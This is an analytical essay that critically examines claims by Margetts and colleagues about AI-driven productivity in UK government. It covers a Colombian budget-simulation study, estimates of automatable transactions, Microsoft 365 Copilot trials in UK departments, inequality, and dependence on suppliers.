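Margetts and colleagues cite a much larger gain from research on Colombia, which they say shows that optimising the allocation of only 10% of public funds can improve a government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. They use the figure to argue that AI could raise policy productivity, meaning how far a given budget advances a government's goals.

The digest of their article does not name the research. It is probably a policy priority inference study, since Castañeda and Guerrero have carried out several for UNDP in Colombia. In one that has been published, *How Likely Are We to Achieve the SDGs at the Current Pace?* (2024), Castañeda, Guerrero and Ruiz used Colombian indicators and spending from 2000 to 2022, with recent budgets sorted by the development target they served. In the simulation, 18% of indicators reached their targets by 2030. When the researchers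 increased the whole budget by 20%, the share rose only to 20%.

They attribute this to bottlenecks. Close to 65% of the indicators did not respond to extra money, presumably because the programmes were badly designed or badly run. Others did, including those for poverty, sanitation and maths scores. Moving money from unresponsive programmes to responsive ones should therefore achieve more than a general increase, and Castañeda and colleagues report that it did in a further simulation. They mention this in an endnote and offer the results on request, but do not give the 10% or 50% figures.

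The 50% is hard to interpret without the original study. If performance means the share of indicators that reach their targets, a 50% improvement on 18% would be 27%. If it means the remaining distance to the targets, the gain could be much larger. The 50% is also the best case, since the claim is "up to" 50%. Describing the change as "only" 10% understates the difficulty, because Guerrero and Castañeda treat 10% as the most that a government would normally move without a crisis. Colombian budget law also restricts moving money between sectors.

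A simulated gain shows that one budget does better than another if the model's assumptions are right. That can help a finance ministry decide which programmes to examine first, but Colombia wouldn't necessarily get the same gain. The estimate is likely to be too high if researchers use the same model to find the best budget and to score it, because the search is more likely to choose a budget whose benefits the model overstates.

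Another reason for caution is that an indicator in the 2020 equations can grow or stand still but cannot fall, so a spending cut can delay progress but never make things worse. Guerrero and Castañeda partly answer this concern by saying that their model moves only money meant to produce improvements and leaves committed spending, such as hospital upkeep, unchanged. A ministry would have to separate the two kinds of spending in its accounts before acting on the results, and the Mexican data did not separate them.

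### Checking the model

Castañeda and colleagues report that over 92% of their simulations reproduced the main features of the Colombian data with a small error. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had tuned the model to the same data. A better test would be to fit the model to data up to 2015, for example, and see how well it predicts the next seven years.

The spillovers are the least reliable part of the model. There are 19,740 possible one-way links between the 141 indicators, and the Mexican data had at most ten yearly changes for estimating these links. Guerrero and Castañeda used a statistical method that keeps few links, and experts removed those that looked false. The two researchers say the links are not causal. In Pearl's terms, the spillovers are associations, and the model can simulate interventions only because the researchers added a theory of how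 governments and officials behave.

They argue that this is the best available approach because national indicators are too coarse for ordinary statistical methods to show what a policy caused. They recommend using the 2020 version alongside expert judgement, for the short and medium term, and to rank priorities rather than forecast exact values.

The choice of model also matters. *Dynamical Model for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) describes a simulation in which every country devotes 30% of its resources to the goals each year instead of 10%, and all the goals come close to success around 2040. The increase is far bigger than in the Colombian study, so the results don't contradict each other. But a minister who saw only the 2026 model might conclude that money was the main obstacle, and would conclude the opposite from the Colombian study alone. This is a good reason to consult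 several models, as the 2022 comment recommends.

### Who chooses the targets

Performance against targets also depends on how hard the targets are. Colombia set some of its targets by projecting past trends, and 41 of the 99 indicators in the 2024 study were already more than 80% of the way to their targets. The choice of indicators also matters. An earlier Colombian exercise projected that 36% of indicators would meet their targets by 2030, twice the share in the 2024 study. Castañeda and colleagues attribute the difference to new indicators from the latest national plan.

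The model also contains a value judgement. Its simulated government tries to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between indicators and targets, so a shortfall in the ethical behaviour of companies matters as much as an equal shortfall in child survival. Few voters would weight the two equally, and the rest would disagree about what the weights should be.

Guerrero and Castañeda reply that the goals come from outside the model, through elections, public consultation or national plans. Researchers can then check whether a government's budget fits the goals it has announced. Mexico's 2019 budget did not, giving climate action less than 1% of the priority, while the simulation gave it more than 10%. They add that such a mismatch may be the fault of unrealistic goals rather than the budget.

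This is useful to a parliament or an opposition party, but it does not settle what the goals should be. In *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization*, Guerrero and Castañeda (2023) found that the best way to share federal money among Mexico's states depended heavily on which goals the government chose. Two parties with different goals could run the same model and each get a budget that suited its own goals. They report that some public bodies have made the method part of their planning, and that they have worked with Public Health Wales and the UK's Office for National Statistics. Guerrero and Castañeda do not say whether any budget changed as a result.

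In September 2025, Dorobantu and Margetts argued in *Why AI needs social science* that social science, and not computer science alone, should shape AI. They added that AI could help to revolutionise social science, as it has the natural sciences. Policy priority inference fits both arguments. It draws on economics and political science to explain why officials waste money, and its simulation lets researchers study dozens of interacting programmes at once.

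## Adopting AI for productivity without widening inequality

Margetts, Dorobantu and Jonathan Bright thought AI could make British government more productive in two ways, one of which was better budgeting. They described both in the *Political Quarterly* in August 2024, soon after Labour won a general election. Labour's manifesto had promised "data-driven public services" in a single phrase, and they wanted to add detail.

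Better budgeting would raise policy productivity. Governments can also raise services productivity, which is how much public service the state delivers for the staff time and money it uses. A benefits office that decides twice as many claims with the same staff has doubled its services productivity, but policy productivity has hardly changed if the benefit does little to reduce poverty. The Colombian result is the evidence for policy productivity. For services productivity, Margetts and colleagues say that around 120 million of the UK government's roughly one billion yearly transactions with citizens are highly automatable with AI.

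### Where the 120 million comes from

The estimate comes from a study by the programme's researchers, with Margetts and Bright among its eight authors. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) listed 377 services run by 57 central government organisations and put their combined volume at 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of those are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. Number-plate cameras and insurers make many of these checks, and no official has to decide anything, so the "one billion" makes the government's paperwork look much bigger than it is. Straub and colleagues excluded such services and kept 201 that require a decision, such as issuing a passport. These handle 143 million transactions.

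For each of the 201 services, a researcher read the web pages, followed the application process and worked out what officials would have to do. The team matched this work to tasks from an international classification of occupations, such as verifying information or filing documents, and found about seven tasks per service on average. Following a method from labour economics, they labelled each task as routine (it follows explicit rules) or non-routine. They called a service highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. Services that met this threshold handle 120 million of the 143 million transactions (84%). Every service at the vehicle licensing agency met it, while appeals against immigration decisions were among the least automatable.

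The method gives every task equal weight because the team had no data on how long each one takes. Suppose an application needs three routine checks of two minutes each and one judgement that takes an hour. The application scores 75% and passes, although the routine work takes only six of the 66 minutes. Straub and colleagues also did not measure how many of the tasks computers already do, and they did not involve the staff who run the services.

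The transaction volumes are uncertain too. The government stopped publishing them in 2017, and the team found figures for only 118 services and estimated the rest from web page visits. Those estimates make up 99 million of the 965 million transactions, but they could be a much larger share of the 143 million.

The study leaves out local councils, the police and the National Health Service (NHS). It also leaves out the work of keeping a service going, so it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for a disability benefit, for example, but not the work on almost 1.4 million existing ones. The figure of 120 million is probably too low for the public sector as a whole, and may be too high for the work that AI could newly take over in central government.

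Margetts and colleagues are also unclear about what the 120 million refers to. They call them "micro-transactions" and give examples such as checking a photo or sorting documents, which are small steps in a decision. Straub and colleagues counted whole transactions. Their result suggests that AI could do most of the steps in 120 million applications, not that it could handle the applications by itself.

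### What a saved minute is worth

To illustrate the opportunity, Straub and colleagues assume that AI saves one minute on each of these transactions. This hypothetical saving totals 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours, which is roughly 1,200 person-years at about 1,650 working hours a year. That is small compared with a civil service of about 500,000 people.

The saving is also small in money. The public sector employs 6.2 million people at a cost of £260 billion, according to *Effective government workforce planning is key*, a July 2026 announcement by the National Audit Office, the state's spending watchdog. That is about £42,000 each, so 1,200 person-years would cost around £50 million. Margetts and colleagues also quote an estimate by an AI company and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, that AI could improve public-sector productivity by £40 billion a year. AI would have to save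 about 13 hours on each of the 120 million transactions to produce that much, so nearly all of the £40 billion would have to come from other work.

Even the £50 million would not automatically reduce government spending. A department spends less only if it cuts staff, hires fewer people or uses fewer contractors, and saving several thousand people a few minutes each doesn't remove anyone from the payroll. Citizens may not notice a difference either if their applications are waiting for a specialist, because sorting the forms faster only gets them into the queue sooner.

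Margetts and colleagues say that public services are "in no state for job cuts" and want AI to improve them. This is a reasonable choice, but it is hard to reconcile with the £40 billion. If departments keep their staff, most of the gain has to come as shorter waits or better decisions, which don't give a finance minister money to spend.

### Staff started before their employers did

Many public-sector workers had taken up AI without waiting for a government programme. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 survey of 938 people who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. Of these, 22% were using generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Use ranged from 36% in universities to 11% in social care. Only 32% thought their workplace had clear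 guidance. The respondents came from a paid online survey panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than the average nurse or teacher.

The comparable figure had risen to 55% by March 2025, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a survey of 999 public-sector workers in the UK and others abroad. The true rise was probably smaller, because the later figure seems to include people who had tried generative AI and stopped, and the second sample covered more occupations. Only 36% of the UK respondents said that their organisation had adopted AI.

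About 80% of users across all the countries said that generative AI made them more productive. Esnaashari and colleagues worry that rising demands will absorb the time AI saves, as had happened to more than half of the users in South Africa. In Britain, by contrast, fewer than 20% of users said that AI had increased what was expected of them, which suggests that few managers have asked for more, even if most users are getting more done.

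### What the trials measured

The best British evidence comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. The largest gave it to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations in late 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). They chose from ranges, such as less than five minutes or more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The trial had no comparison group, so the result depends on how accurately users guessed the time their work would have taken without Copilot.

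A better-designed study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. That is about an hour and a half a week, whereas NHS staff in the 2023 survey had thought AI could save them a whole day a week. The times were still self-reported, and the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues.

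The smallest and most revealing trial was the Department for Business and Trade's pilot of 1,000 Copilot licences, about 30% of which went to randomly chosen staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), users kept a diary of each task. If they threw away what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the researchers counted the time as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from two hours per task to 0.6 hours. On average, Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting documents, but lost 0.6 hours on scheduling meetings.

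The researchers then watched six users and five non-users at work.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to settle how good Copilot was. But the diaries recorded a time saving on data analysis, while the observed users were slower and less accurate than their colleagues. This discrepancy is a good reason to be careful with the 26-minute and 19-minute figures.

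The department found no robust evidence that saved time was leading to higher productivity. It had not made this a main aim and collected little data on it, so productivity may have risen unmeasured. Some users said they had moved on to more strategic work, and others had gone to training sessions or taken a lunchtime walk. A walk may well benefit the official without shortening the wait for people who need a decision.

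All three trials used versions of Copilot from late 2024 and early 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since, so the spreadsheet result is a poor guide to what current tools can do. The trials also tested a different kind of work from the 120 million transactions. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, and testing an assistant that summarises meetings provides little evidence about automating benefit claims.

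The government's accounts also don't show what AI has contributed so far. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports £16 billion of efficiencies and other savings in 2025–26, but the departmental totals don't separate out AI. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that departments track overall spending but lack a detailed understanding of costs, which makes it hard to see where productivity could improve. An office can't show that AI has reduced the cost of processing a licence application if it doesn't know what that cost is.

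### Who gains and who is left out

Margetts and colleagues call growing inequity the "greatest fear" about AI. They cite American research that attributes 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2016 to technology that replaced workers who did not get enough training or other help. They expect AI to reinforce this trend unless governments steer it. They favour what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls a "pro-human" direction, in which AI takes over tasks that staff find tedious and people keep making the decisions. Bright and colleagues cite a private-sector study in which generative AI helped novices and low-skilled workers most. This supports using AI to assist staff rather than replace them, because workers benefit only if they keep their jobs.

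Margetts told Pearson that parts of people's jobs are much more likely to disappear than whole jobs, and that any losses usually come slowly. She accepted that lower-paid staff are less likely to get training for other work. Early trials partly support that concern. In the Government Digital Service's trial, about 55% of the middle grades agreed with the listed benefits of Copilot, compared with about 45% of junior staff. The most senior staff were also at about 45%, so rank alone doesn't explain the difference. AI can also narrow gaps. Neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues, and one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field".

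The main worry for the public is access. During the pandemic, over a million children and their families lacked an adequate device or connection at home, and a chatbot is no use to them. These families get a worse service if a council closes its phone line to pay for a chatbot, but they may get through sooner if the chatbot takes the simple questions and the council keeps its staff on the phones. AI could widen or narrow the gap in access, depending on what managers do with the time it saves.

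Margetts and colleagues cite research for the Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, which found that spending £1.4 billion on digital skills and inclusion could bring the economy up to £13.7 billion in benefits. Not all of that money would return to the government. They also suggest that language models could ask people about their problems with public services, such as getting a doctor's appointment. This is a good idea, but people who are offline would never see the question, so a department would need to ask them by phone or in person.

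The remaining concern is bias, which Margetts and colleagues would deal with through the government's ethics guidance. But Amsterdam's experience with its welfare model suggests that careful testing can find a bias without removing it.

### The five recommendations since 2024

Ministers had announced **a central digital body** by the time the article appeared. They reused the name Government Digital Service, gave the body wider responsibilities and placed it in the science and technology department. Margetts later described it as strong. But the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the government for having a vision without a detailed, measurable plan. In October 2026 the government promised an action plan by the end of the year for a taskforce on outdated computer systems, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how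 much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

**Expertise in departments.** Margetts and colleagues wanted every large department to have a digital leader at director-general level, close to the top of the civil service. The government has told all public-sector organisations to put a digital leader on their executive committee by the end of 2026. It also aims to raise digital staff from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary correspondence. Mian (2026), the science and technology department's top official, told MPs in July that workforce reform and training were under way. Doubling the digital workforce will be difficult if the state still cannot match private salaries, one of the four barriers Dorobantu identified in 2019.

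The proposed minimum standard of digital access would cover the connection, devices and skills a person needs, and a central unit would be responsible for it. The government published a Digital Inclusion Action Plan in February 2025. The standard would add a way to count the households that fall below it and to judge whether the plan is working.

**Guidance for staff.** The UK government issued a framework on generative AI in January 2024 and a broader AI Playbook in February 2025. A month after the Playbook, Esnaashari and colleagues found that only 8% of their British respondents had heard of the framework. Even that figure may be too high, since 9% of the American respondents also said they knew of it. Many of the British respondents were teachers or nurses, who had less reason to read a document written for central government. Still, 65% of them said there was not enough guidance. Esnaashari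 and colleagues suggest providing it through supervisors, induction and the tools themselves. Formal courses may not be enough. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot, while attending the department's own sessions made little difference to satisfaction.

To support independent research, Margetts and colleagues proposed an innovation fund, or research grants that match departments' published questions. Their own programme, which had produced the transaction estimate and the 2023 survey, wound down the following year. Departments have meanwhile evaluated Copilot themselves. The Department for Business and Trade published unflattering results, so self-evaluation can be candid, but a department that has bought a tool has an interest in finding that it works.

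### Hype and dependence on suppliers

The government has its own estimate, that digital technology could save up to £45 billion a year. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this hype and said that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, said in May 2026 that the figure was "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, complained earlier that year that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when productivity gains would arrive. He also said that civil servants would not become "magically more productive" just because the government had bought AI platforms, according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*.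 The same criticism applies to the £40 billion that Margetts and colleagues quote.

Adopting AI slowly also has risks. In 2024 AI was not yet widely used across government bodies, though 70% of those surveyed were piloting or planning it, according to the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*. Some of their staff were already using it. Esnaashari and colleagues point out that workers without an approved tool are likely to use a consumer one on consumer terms, where the privacy risks are greatest. If a department waits for a perfect plan before adopting AI, its staff may use it anyway without the department knowing.

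The committee's other main worry was dependence on a few large suppliers, such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the American data company Palantir. Margetts and colleagues share this worry, saying that after decades of outsourcing its computer systems, the state now also relies on Silicon Valley for cloud computing and language models. They accept that private firms will always have a role but call in-house expertise "a must". They see two government bodies as a counterweight to the suppliers: the AI incubator, which builds tools for departments, and the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

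In-house experts can tell a department whether a product works, write a contract that the department can leave, and build smaller tools themselves. They can do less to reduce dependence on language models, which very few organisations can afford to build. Bright and colleagues' survey led them to ask whether governments should invest in their own models, and Esnaashari and colleagues think the question has become more pressing.

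In its October 2026 response to the committee, the government agreed to develop a strategy for ending lock-in, with more internal capacity and greater use of open standards. It neither promised nor ruled out using the break clause in Palantir's contract for an NHS data platform. It said that its financial systems do not allow it to publish annual figures for digital spending, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether in-house teams are replacing suppliers or adding to total spending. Leaving a supplier also gets harder once staff rely on its product. In the Government Digital Service's trial, 82% of users said they would not want to return to working without Copilot, which strengthens Microsoft's position when the licences come up for renewal.
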